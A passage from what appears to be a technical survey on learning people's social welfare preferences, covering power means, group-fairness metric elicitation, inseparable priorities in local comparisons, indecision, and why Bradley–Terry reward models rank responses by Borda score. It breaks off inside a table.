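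The logistic noise is a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an outcome's score is $\tau\log M_p(u)$. Under Nash welfare, for example, Dan would choose (5, 5, 5) over (9, 9, 1) 54% of the time if $\tau=1$ and 81% of the time if $\tau=10$. The learner estimates $\tau$ as well. The result for logistic noise, in the last row, bounds the error in the predicted probabilities, whereas the other results for comparisons bound the share of wrong predictions. The absence of $d$ from the last row when the weights are known therefore doesn't show that learning is easier than with perfect comparisons.

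The loss can have several local minima as $p$ varies, so Pardeshi and colleagues try 71 exponents from −3.5 to 3.5. For each one, they adjust the weights and $\tau$ by gradient descent from several starting points, and they keep the combination with the lowest loss. The search took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They have no proof that the descent always finds the best weights, though it did well in their tests.

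Those tests used realistic utilities from a food charity. Earlier researchers had modelled how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members valued hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues then simulated a judge with random weights and an exponent of 2.72 for the welfare scores, or −1.62 for the comparisons. More data and less noise brought the learned weights closer to the true ones. The learned exponent was less stable with comparisons than with scores, probably because changing a negative exponent has little effect on the predictions. With an exponent of 1.62, the estimates from comparisons were much steadier.

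In a separate test with fully artificial utilities, only 71.4% of the training comparisons were correct on average, but a learner given the weights still predicted the judge's true preferences with more than 93% accuracy. When the learner also had to learn the weights, accuracy fell as the group grew. These results are encouraging for the algorithm, but every judge used a power mean, so they don't test whether people do.

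### Estimates for people and language models

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. With the value of going from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. A power mean with an exponent of about 0.52 fits the median answers. A judge with that exponent would prefer three people to have life satisfaction of 9, 9 and 1 rather than 5, 5 and 5, although the survey didn't ask about people who start below 2.

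The wording of the question seems to matter a lot. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), people chose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction, and 87% showed an aversion to inequality in society. Layard and Oparina compare this study with their own survey by setting the value of a rise from 2 to 4 at 100. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in the survey but only about 2 to 13 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' results. A power mean would need an exponent between about −2.3 and −0.8 to match the gambles, and a judge with such an exponent would choose (5, 5, 5).

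In Layard and Oparina's survey, the 21% of respondents who said the questions made no sense at all tended to value every step equally, which looks like utilitarianism but may just be confusion. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, the implied exponent was 0.39.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, put comparison questions to language models instead. Their method finds an approximate power mean, and the number of questions it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the search space. It converged quickly and revealed differences between the models' social preferences. A developer who is still unsure of the right exponent can prepare policies for several exponents, an approach that *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) develops for reinforcement learning.

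### Fairness that depends on several people at once

Learning a power mean is relatively easy because it involves no real interactions between members. As Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, show, a power mean with a finite exponent and equal weights satisfies

$$\psi_p\big(M_p(u)\big)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi_p(u_i),\qquad \psi_p(t)=\frac{t^p-1}{p},$$

with $\psi_0(t)=\log t$. Since $\psi_p$ is an increasing function, the power mean ranks outcomes exactly as a sum of transformed utilities does, with one term for each person. Unequal weights only multiply the terms.

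This excludes any judge whose view of Ana and Ben depends on how Chloe is doing. Suppose Dan has to choose between utilities of 4 each for Ana and Ben, and 8 for Ana with 2 for Ben. Chloe's utility is the same either way, so it cancels from the sum and can't affect his choice. But someone who dislikes gaps between people might take it into account. One such judge subtracts a penalty for the gap between every pair:

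$$W(u)=\sum_i u_i-\delta\sum_{i<j}|u_i-u_j|.$$

With $\delta=0.4$, this judge prefers the equal split if Chloe has 4 (12 to 9.2) and the unequal split if she has 10 (13.6 to 13.2). The formula is related to the Gini index of income inequality. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007) study it in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* as part of a larger family of welfare functions, which are weighted sums of the lowest utility in each subset of members. The Gini-type formula belongs to this family because $|a-b|=a+b-2\min(a,b)$, so it needs terms only for single members and pairs.

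Representing the lowest utility among three people requires a three-way term. Suppose each friend's utility is either 1 or 2. The lowest is 2 only if all three friends have 2, so an egalitarian judge is indifferent among the other seven possibilities. This is the same pattern as Ana's full-team preference, so no increasing transformation can reduce the interaction order below three. A power mean with a very negative exponent approximates egalitarian choices, but the exponents that Pardeshi and colleagues tried don't reproduce all of them. Even with an exponent of −3.5, a judge prefers (2.5, 9, 9) to (3, 3, 3).

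A learner can still infer preferences of this kind from comparisons. *Active Preference Learning Based on Generalized Gini Functions* (Bourdache and Perny, 2019) uses a welfare function that gives the worst-off person a weight of $\alpha_1$, the next $\alpha_2$, and so on, with weights that never increase. Each answer puts a linear constraint on the weights. For example, if Dan prefers (5, 5, 5) to (9, 9, 1), then $\alpha_1>\alpha_2+\alpha_3$. The learner asks the judge to compare its current recommendation with the alternative that could beat it by the most, given the answers so far, and stops when the possible loss is small enough.

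Bourdache and Perny give an example with three possible plans for three people:

| Utilities | Sum | Lowest | Welfare with weights 1, 2/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 61, 37) | 168 | 37 | 101 |
| (55, 49, 48) | 152 | 48 | 99 |
| (71, 50, 45) | 166 | 45 | 102 |

The first plan has the highest sum of utilities, the second has the highest minimum utility, and the third scores highest under the compromise weights. Miranda and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind needs no terms beyond pair terms exactly when its weights fall in equal steps, as 1, 2/3 and 1/3 do but the egalitarian weights 1, 0 and 0 do not.

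Power means also rule out judges whose attitude to inequality depends on how well off everyone is, because multiplying all the utilities by the same number never changes a power mean's ranking. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject that property for medical triage. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis they try to save as many lives as possible. In one of their welfare functions, the weight on the worst-off patient equals the level of welfare itself, which gives

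$$v=\frac{\text{average}}{1+\text{average}-\text{lowest}}.$$

This function ranks a 45% chance of survival for everyone above a 20% chance for half the patients and an 80% chance for the other half. If every chance is divided by ten, it ranks the unequal option higher. A learner restricted to power means could not fit both rankings.

### Fairness between groups

Developers face a similar problem when a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, makes decisions about several groups of people. A bank's classifier might wrongly refuse loans to one group more often than to another, and the bank has to decide how much overall accuracy to give up to close the gap. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, learn this trade-off by asking a judge to compare classifiers. They assume that the judge wants to minimise

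$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{weighted errors}+\lambda\times\text{weighted gaps between pairs of groups}.$$

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, with only one kind of error and all weights equal to one. One classifier has error rates of 5% for one group and 15% for the other, and a second classifier has an error rate of 12% for both. A judge who chooses the second classifier must have a $\lambda$ above 1/6.

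In general, the learner has to find the error weights, the gap weights and $\lambda$, and the absolute values in the gaps make the metric non-linear. Hiranandani and colleagues choose questions that avoid this difficulty:

1. First they compare classifiers that have the same error rates for every group. All the gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on the error weights, which a series of binary searches can find.
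2. Then they give some groups a trivial classifier that always predicts the same class. This fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values disappear and the metric becomes linear. Repeating this for different divisions of the groups gives enough equations to find the weight of every gap.
3. With both sets of weights known, a final binary search finds $\lambda$.

The number of questions grows with the number of pairs of groups. With three groups and three classes, the settings in the paper's experiments require several thousand comparisons, which is a lot to ask of one person. The paper suggests that the judge could also be a panel of experts or a whole population of users, whose behaviour under two classifiers would show which one they prefer.

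The researchers tested the method on simulated judges, using 100 random metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups. The learned metrics were close to the true ones, though errors in the gap weights grew with the number of classes and groups. On four real datasets, the learned metrics ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the simulated judges did, and matched the judges' rankings more closely than standard metrics such as accuracy did. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to metrics with squared terms. The original metric can't represent a judge who looks only at the worst-served of three or more groups, because that preference needs a term that involves more than two groups.

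### Where the utilities come from

To learn Dan's exponent, the assistant needs the friends' utilities on a common scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose it records every utility as 10 points higher. Everyone's preferences and the differences between utilities stay the same, but Dan's choice is now between (15, 15, 15) and (19, 19, 11), and preferring the first plan implies an exponent below about −1.5 instead of below 0.29. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so an assistant that learned the friends' utilities from their own comparisons would need another justification for where it set zero. The charity's utilities also came from models trained on comparisons. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are imperfect and leave the effect of errors in them to future work.

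Differences in units cause a separate problem. If the assistant records Chloe's utilities at twice their true size, a learner with free weights can compensate by dividing her weight by $2^p$ and rescaling all the weights to add up to one. The exponent and the predictions are unaffected. But the learned weight then depends on both how much Dan cares about Chloe and the units of her utilities, so a low weight isn't evidence that he neglects her. Layard and Oparina avoid the issue by assuming that a point of life satisfaction means the same for everyone, which they concede is "surely not perfect".

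Halpern and colleagues report that if the utilities are unknown and each annotator makes only one comparison, the comparisons are not enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian objective would favour, even under restricted models of people's preferences.

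## Preferences about a whole decision rule that single-case comparisons miss

So far Dan has judged one outing at a time. But an assistant that plans every Saturday needs a decision rule, which specifies what to do in each possible case, and Dan may care about the pattern of its decisions. Suppose the friends have won one concert ticket for this Saturday and one for the next. Ana and Ben would enjoy either concert equally, and Dan thinks they should get one ticket each. If the assistant asks him who should get the first ticket without mentioning the second, he can't give a useful answer, because the right choice depends on who gets the other one.

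The assistant's question is a local comparison, a choice between two decisions in one case that leaves out all other cases. Researchers have used local comparisons to learn how people want algorithms to allocate kidneys and food donations. Flanigan and Si study what the answers can reveal about preferences over whole decision rules.

### How one decision changes the value of a rule

A decision rule $F$ assigns an output $F(x)$ to every case $x$. To compare two outputs $y$ and $y'$ in a case $x$, Flanigan and Si start from a rule $F$, which they call the background rule. They write $F_{x\to y}$ for the rule that gives $y$ in case $x$ and follows $F$ everywhere else.

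They suppose that a person judges rules by several priorities, such as equality or loyalty to family. Priority $j$ gives every rule a utility $u_j(F)$, scaled so that no two rules differ by more than 1. It also has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to one. When one decision changes from $y'$ to $y$, the priority's value changes by the gap

$$\text{gap}=u_j(F_{x\to y})-u_j(F_{x\to y'}).$$

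A positive gap means that $y$ is better by that priority, given what the rule does in the other cases. How the gap varies with the background determines the kind of priority.

| Kind of priority | Gap across background rules | Example with the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly separable | Always the same | Each ticket Ana gets is equally valuable |
| Separable | Always the same sign | Ana should get tickets, but her second matters less |
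| Inseparable | Positive for some, negative for others | Ana should get about 60% of the tickets |
| Perfectly inseparable | $+\delta$ for exactly half, $-\delta$ for the other half | Ana and Ben should get one each |

A priority that depends on several cases together is often inseparable. Under egalitarianism, a rule is judged by how much the worst-off person receives on average across the cases. Proportionality sets a target share of the benefits for each group and lowers a rule's score by the squared distance between the group's actual share and its target. Equal treatment requires a rule to make matching decisions in cases that differ only in a protected characteristic. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and a hiring rule compares each of them with Chloe. If the rule picks Ben over Chloe, equal treatment requires it to pick Ana over Chloe too, but if it picks Chloe over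 Ben, it must also pick Chloe over Ana. Flanigan and Si show that each of these priorities can be perfectly inseparable.

### The four rules for two tickets

With two tickets and two friends, there are four possible rules. In Flanigan and Si's version of egalitarianism, a rule's value is twice the average benefit of the worse-off person. A friend who gets one of the two tickets has an average benefit of 1/2, so an even split has a value of 1. The last column gives each rule's value for someone who wants to favour family, assuming Ana is Dan's sister.

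| First ticket | Second ticket | Egalitarian value | Family value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 0 | 1 |
| Ana | Ben | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ben | Ana | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four rules can serve as the background for the question about the first ticket. Two of them give the second ticket to Ben. Under those backgrounds, giving the first ticket to Ana instead of Ben raises the egalitarian value from 0 to 1, so the gap in her favour is $+1$. The other two give the second ticket to Ana, and the gap is $-1$. An egalitarian judge therefore favours Ana under half the backgrounds and Ben under the other half, by the same amount. The question about the second ticket works the same way. The family gap, however, is 1/2 in Ana's favour under every background.

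Preferences can still depend on other cases in larger tasks, which may be less symmetrical. Flanigan and Si consider tasks with at least three possible recipients, in which each case offers a good to one of two people. If every such case can occur and people benefit only from what they receive, egalitarianism is inseparable at every question. Suppose one case offers a good to Ana or Ben. If everyone except Ana receives something in the other cases, an egalitarian judge wants Ana to win this one, because otherwise she gets nothing. The same judge favours Ben if he is the only person who receives nothing elsewhere.

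### Why unlimited answers leave no trace

Dan doesn't know the background when he answers, so he has to reduce all the gaps to one number, such as their average or maximum. Flanigan and Si allow many methods, provided that the order of the backgrounds doesn't matter and that equal gaps reduce to their common value. Dan does this for each priority and adds up the weighted evidence for each friend. The difference between the two totals, multiplied by $\beta$, goes into the logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent answers.

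Under these assumptions, a perfectly inseparable priority leaves no trace in local comparisons. The proof has four steps:

1. For the choice of Ana over Ben, the list of gaps contains $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ equally often.
2. For the choice of Ben over Ana, every sign flips. The list then contains the same numbers in a different order.
3. Because the order doesn't matter, the priority provides equal evidence for both friends, which cancels out of the difference.
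4. The other priorities keep their relative weights. Removing the inseparable one and rescaling the remaining weights only multiplies the difference by a constant, and a change in $\beta$ can undo that.

Suppose Dan gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The difference in evidence is $0.1\times 1/2=0.05$, and if $\beta=10$, he chooses Ana 62% of the time for each ticket. Someone who cares only about family, but whose $\beta$ is 1, also chooses her 62% of the time. A learner given Dan's $\beta$ could infer that 90% of his weight was on something other than family, but his answers wouldn't show what it was.

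Even unlimited local comparisons are therefore consistent with any weight on equality from zero up to, but not including, one. A learner that assumes separability attributes Dan's answers to family loyalty and gives both tickets to Ana. Under Dan's weights, that rule is worth 0.1 and an even split is worth 0.95, so the loss, or regret, is 0.85. The worst rule, which gives both tickets to Ben, has a regret of 0.95. In general, if family has a weight of $\varepsilon$, the learner's regret is $1-3\varepsilon/2$ and the worst rule's is $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the learner's choice gets closer to the worst rule as Dan puts more weight on equality.

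The evidence also cancels with any number of tickets that both friends value equally. Swapping Ana's and Ben's names throughout a background rule changes the sign of the egalitarian gap but not its size. The backgrounds therefore form pairs with opposite gaps, so the evidence cancels even if the gaps differ in size from pair to pair.

### What Bradley–Terry models assume

Flanigan and Si prove that when Bradley–Terry and similar models score each output in each case separately, they describe all the judges who are never undecided and whose priorities are all perfectly separable, and only those judges.

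To see this, suppose first that a rule's value is the total $\sum_x V(x,F(x))$ for some scores $V(x,y)$. Changing one decision changes one term of the sum, so the gap is $V(x,y)-V(x,y')$ under every background. Conversely, suppose that every gap is the same under all backgrounds. Fix any starting rule, and let the score of output $y$ in case $x$ be the value of that rule after its output in case $x$ is changed to $y$. The differences between these scores equal the gaps, so the scores predict the same answers. We can also reach any other rule from the starting rule by changing one case at a time. Earlier changes don't affect the value of later ones, so a rule's value is the sum of its scores across cases, plus a constant. The best rule therefore chooses the best output in each case.

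Egalitarian judges are ruled out by scoring each case separately, not by the logistic curve. If the assistant asked Dan to compare the four complete rules, a Bradley–Terry model could represent his preference as easily as Ana's preference for a full team. The reward model of a language model also scores each case separately. A user might want a chatbot to recommend male and female authors equally often across all its conversations, but equal frequency is not a property of any single recommendation.

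### When the answers mislead the learner

Inseparable priorities that don't cancel exactly can make the answers misleading. Suppose Dan cares only about proportionality and wants Ana to get 55% of the tickets and Ben 45%. With two tickets, an even split comes closest. Its value is −0.005, compared with −0.405 if Ana gets both and −0.605 if Ben does.

Giving Ana the first ticket raises the value by 0.6 if Ben gets the second, but lowers it by 0.4 if she gets the second too. The average gap is 0.1 in her favour, so Dan leans towards Ana when the assistant asks about the first ticket, and for the same reason when it asks about the second. A judge who wanted Ana to have as many tickets as possible would give the same answers. A learner that assumes separability therefore gives her both tickets, which has a regret of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the worst rule.

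If the target for Ana is $1/2+\varepsilon$, the two regrets are $1/2-2\varepsilon$ and $1/2+2\varepsilon$. A judge who is almost neutral between the friends can therefore end up with a rule that is almost as bad as possible. More data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong explanation. But a learner that accounted for Dan's concern for proportionality could interpret the same answers correctly, so the mistake here comes from the assumed structure, not a lack of information.

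When a judge has several priorities, an inseparable one can hide or reverse the evidence from the others. It can also produce circular choices that no separable model fits, which would at least alert the learner to a problem. All these regrets come from small tasks designed to show possible failures, so they don't measure how much a real project would lose.

### What the judge assumes about the other cases

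The no-trace result depends on Dan treating all backgrounds alike, which he may not do. If he thinks Ben will get the second ticket with probability $p$ and averages the gaps using that probability, the egalitarian evidence for giving Ana the first ticket is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. With $p=0.8$ it is 0.6, so his wish for equality affects his answer.

This may not help the learner. If Dan expects the assistant to favour Ben, he will answer "Ana" to both questions, and the learner will give her both tickets. If he has a plan where Ana goes first and Ben second, his answers will lead to an even split. The learner also can't separate Dan's weight on equality from his guess about the background. A weight of 0.5 with $p=0.9$ gives the same evidence (0.4) as a weight of 0.8 with $p=0.75$.

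Guesses of this kind could also make answers unstable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to make the same choices between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, and Flanigan and Si cite the study as evidence that such answers can be unstable. A person who imagined different backgrounds on different days could change their answers without changing their priorities, although tiredness or a real change of mind could also change their answers.

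The obvious remedy is to state the background. Suppose the assistant tells Dan that Ben is getting the second ticket and then asks who should get the first. Dan is comparing two complete rules, an even split and a rule that gives Ben everything. With weights of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, the difference in value is 0.95 in Ana's favour. If the assistant says instead that Ana is getting the second ticket, the difference is 0.85 in Ben's favour. Family loyalty contributes 0.05 in Ana's favour in both cases, while equality contributes 0.9 in favour of whoever is not getting the second ticket. If the learner knows that these are Dan's two priorities, it can determine the ratio of their weights from the two choice frequencies, whatever the value of $\beta$.

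Comparing whole rules becomes harder as the number of cases grows. Twenty cases with two possible outputs each allow 1,048,576 rules, and nobody can take in a long list of decisions at a glance. A summary of each rule may be enough if the judge cares only about totals. Hiranandani and colleagues' judges compared classifiers by their error rates for each group, so every question showed any gap between the groups. But a summary has to include whatever the judge cares about, and group error rates don't show whether a classifier treats two nearly identical applicants differently.

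### The same problem in committee elections

Voters face Dan's difficulty when they elect a committee one seat at a time. *Structured Voting for Structured Committees* (2022) describes an election, first studied by Thomas Ratliff, in which a college's faculty elected a committee to choose the college's president. Three academic divisions each had two candidates, and the whole faculty voted separately on each division's seat. Almost everyone wanted a committee with both men and women, but voters could not express this on their ballots.

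The voters also ranked all eight possible committees, and for more than half of the voters, the best and worst committees shared at least one candidate. If a voter's preferences were separable and had no ties, the best committee would contain their preferred candidate from every division and the worst would contain the other three, so the two couldn't overlap. This is direct evidence of inseparable preferences among real voters, though only from one election where the mix of members clearly mattered.

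*Complexities of electing diverse committees* (Ratliff and Saari, 2014) describes a real election in which every voter wanted gender diversity and voted accordingly, but only men won. This can happen with three voters and three seats, where each seat has one male and one female candidate. If each voter chooses one woman and two men, but each picks the woman for a different seat, every man wins by two votes to one, although nobody voted for an all-male committee. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2011) gives a similar example with 13 voters and three yes-or-no questions. "No" wins each question by 7 to 6, although nobody voted no on all three.

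Ranking the candidates individually doesn't solve the problem. Two voters may submit the same ranking even though one thinks the top two candidates would work well together and the other would never want both elected. *Manipulability of consular election rules* (2016) points out that a rule that uses only these rankings has to treat the two voters alike. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) notes that in referendums on several proposals at once, voters have to guess the overall outcome before they can express their preferences, just as Dan has to guess about the second ticket.

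Some voting methods let voters state what their preferences depend on. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes conditional ballots, proposed by Barrot and Lang, on which a voter can approve a candidate only if certain others are, or are not, on the committee. More expressive ballots also demand more of voters, and *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) warns that some formats require people to learn a complicated way of writing down their preferences, which is often unacceptable. Asking only for a voter's favourite committee is much easier, but leaves out most of the voter's preferences.

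Asking about each issue separately still works well in many cases. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) cites research finding that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare programmes. But those are preferences about separate policies. The finding is less reassuring for someone who wants a decision rule to be fair, because fairness is often about the pattern of decisions.

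### Judges who can't decide

Forcing judges to choose an option can distort learning even when every priority is separable. Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons why a judge might be undecided, both of which a forced choice hides. If $s^+$ is the total evidence for one option and $s^-$ the total for the other, the judge is indifferent when $s^++s^-$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. The judge is conflicted when there is enough evidence overall but it is too evenly balanced, so that $|s^+-s^-|$ is less than $\tau_\kappa(s^++s^-)$. With both thresholds at 0.25, a judge with evidence of 0.06 against 0.02 is indifferent, and one with 0.50 against 0.40 is conflicted.

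People do seem to have this trouble. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed people about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had no dependents. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", the participant said. Flanigan and Si examined 20 of the interviews, each with three comparisons, and found signs of indecision in 18, including eight with signs in at least two comparisons. These figures probably overstate how common indecision is, because the interviewers chose comparisons they expected to be difficult, and Flanigan and Si counted hedges such as "probably" as signs.

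McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, provide a more direct test. They asked two groups of about 60 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in 15 different cases. Only one group could choose to flip a coin instead, and it did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). When people in that group chose a patient, they picked the more popular one 89% of the time, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. If undecided people guessed when forced to choose, the second figure would have been about 77%. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, undecided people must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time. A learner therefore can't recover the answers that undecided people give when forced to choose by ignoring their coin flips or by splitting their votes equally between the two patients.

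Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when a learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model but people answer differently when undecided. Each case had five candidates with five features, and each priority favoured candidates with a high value on one feature. The table gives average results for 40 random sets of weights, with both thresholds at 0.25. The average loss is a share of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible difference.

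| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that separates the candidates | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rule usually made good choices, even though the error in the weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum. The distortions matter more if developers want to interpret the weights or if a rare bad decision would be very harmful, and both concerns apply to a kidney allocation rule.

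Letting people say that they are undecided can also speed up learning. A report of indecision can show that the two sides are close, and this narrows the possible weights much more than a choice, which shows only which side has more evidence. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had an average loss of 0.03% after 25 questions. The loss was 1.2% with forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 1.8% when the learner discarded the undecided answers. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted made almost no further difference. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions.

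These gains may shrink in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of choosing. The learner also picked its own questions, and Flanigan and Si expect that the reports could be less useful if questions were chosen randomly. Using language models as judges could remove almost all information about indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models rarely chose to flip a coin between two patients, and rewording the option, for example as "both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference.

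The simulations included only separable priorities, but reports of conflict might also reveal some inseparable ones. The no-trace proof applies to forced answers, which depend only on the difference between the two sides. If Dan summarizes the possible backgrounds by their largest gap, his wish for equality provides strong evidence for both friends, and he may report a conflict. If he uses the average, the wish provides no evidence for either, and he may report indifference. Even a report of conflict wouldn't show that equality was the cause.

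### Asking for the priorities themselves

Asking Dan directly is a simpler way to find out that he cares about equality. Flanigan and Si suggest that a learner first ask people to describe in words how a rule should and shouldn't behave. It would then ask for comparisons and the reasons behind them, add any new priorities to the list, and reinterpret the earlier answers. Once each priority has a utility function, every answer restricts the possible weights, and the learner can choose questions that narrow them down quickly.

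This would prevent the mistake with the 55% target, because the learner would know that Dan cares about shares. It wouldn't reveal how much weight he gives to a perfectly inseparable priority, because forced local comparisons contain no evidence of that weight even when the learner knows the priority exists. To learn that weight, the assistant would still need to state the background or ask about whole rules.

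Translating words into utility functions is also difficult, and Flanigan and Si haven't tested their proposal on people. If Dan says that both friends should get something, he may mean that each should get at least one ticket, or that the one with fewer tickets should have as many as possible. With two tickets, the two readings agree. With ten, a nine-to-one split fully satisfies the first reading but has an egalitarian value of only 0.2 under the second. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner stay uncertain about such translations and ask more questions when the difference matters. The assistant could ask Dan to compare a nine-to-one split with an even one.

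## How Bradley–Terry reward models combine people who disagree

A company that trains a chatbot usually has many annotators with different views. It normally pools their comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry model, as if a single person who wavers had made them all. When the annotators really do want different things, fitting the model amounts to using a voting rule, even if nobody at the company meant to choose one.

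Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators always choose the response they rank higher. If the data contain many comparisons, with the same number for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
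|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when B actually wins only 40% of the time.

### Why the fit follows Borda's rule

The fitted scores rank the responses by Borda score, or average win rate against random rivals. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. B has 40% against A and 100% against C, which average to 0.7, and C has 40% and 0%, which average to 0.2. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two rankings always agree when every response has its own free score:

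1. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $D$. With unlimited data, the learner minimises
$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r_y-r_z)\big].$$
2. If the learner raises the score of one response $y$ slightly, the loss changes at the rate
$$D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r_y-r_z)-P(y\succ z)\big],$$
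which is the predicted win rate of $y$ minus its actual win rate, averaged over rivals.
3. At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, so
$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r_y-r_z)\big].$$
The left side is the Borda score of $y$.
4. The right side is $f(r_y)$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r_z)]$ is the same function for every response and always rises with $t$. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

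The numbers in the table agree with the third step. The model is wrong about every pair, but its predictions for B (58% against A and 82% against C) average to 70%, which matches B's true average win rate. The fit reproduces each response's overall win rate by sacrificing accuracy on individual pairs.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the third step to Zermelo's original paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford in 1957, but they and several later writers assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for language models in 2024. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends it to fits with a penalty on large scores. The penalty keeps the scores finite when one response wins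 every comparison, and it doesn't change their order.

Training the policy can magnify a small difference in scores. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the response with the highest Borda score gains the most relative to its starting probability. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and B's score is 0.31 higher than A's. A chatbot that originally gave A and B equally often would, after training, give B about 21 times as often as A, although most annotators prefer A.

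### The case for and against Borda

The best argument for choosing B is that everyone finds it acceptable. No annotator ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Borda's rule generally favours responses that do reasonably well with everybody over those that divide people. A developer may want this for a chatbot whose users differ widely.

Critics object that the same tendency favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A second problem is that including C changes whether A or B scores higher. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score.

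Rankings show the order of people's preferences but not their strength. A defender of Borda can argue that the position of C gives some evidence of strength, since the 40% put C between B and A, which suggests they think A is much worse than B, while the 60% rank B directly below A. But the 40% may still barely care which response they get, and the 60% may care a great deal. Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose because this information is missing. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

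### Which comparisons the annotators make

Borda scores also depend on which rivals the annotators see. Suppose a fraction $p_C$ of the sampled responses are C. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, B's Borda score minus A's is

$$0.4\,p_C-0.1\,(1-p_C),$$

so B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and A wins if it makes up less. The annotators' views are the same in both cases. Developers usually sample the responses from a language model, so a response's score depends partly on what that model tends to write.

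The proof above also assumes that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. If the developer chooses pairs in some other way, each response's predicted number of wins still equals its actual number, but the function in the fourth step differs between responses, so the ranking may not follow the Borda ranking. In the example, A overtakes B once the annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs. Pukdee and colleagues describe this weighting by frequency. It lets a developer change the winner by giving some existing answers more weight, without asking anybody a new question.

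### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B, and annotators are indifferent among the four versions. C now makes up only a sixth of the candidates, so B gains less from always beating it, and A gets the highest score instead of B. Conversely, someone who wants B to win can add paraphrases of C.

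Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an existing response hardly affects the result. More exactly, for every tolerance $\delta$ there must be a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes each existing score by at most $\delta$ and gives the copy a score within $\delta$ of the original's. They measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, and assume that an annotator's opinion changes only gradually with that distance. They prove that the standard fit is not robust to approximate clones, even when the data match the population's win rates exactly.

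Their remedy gives every response a weight, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the candidates sit at three of its corners:

| Candidate | Weight | Weight after adding a near-copy |
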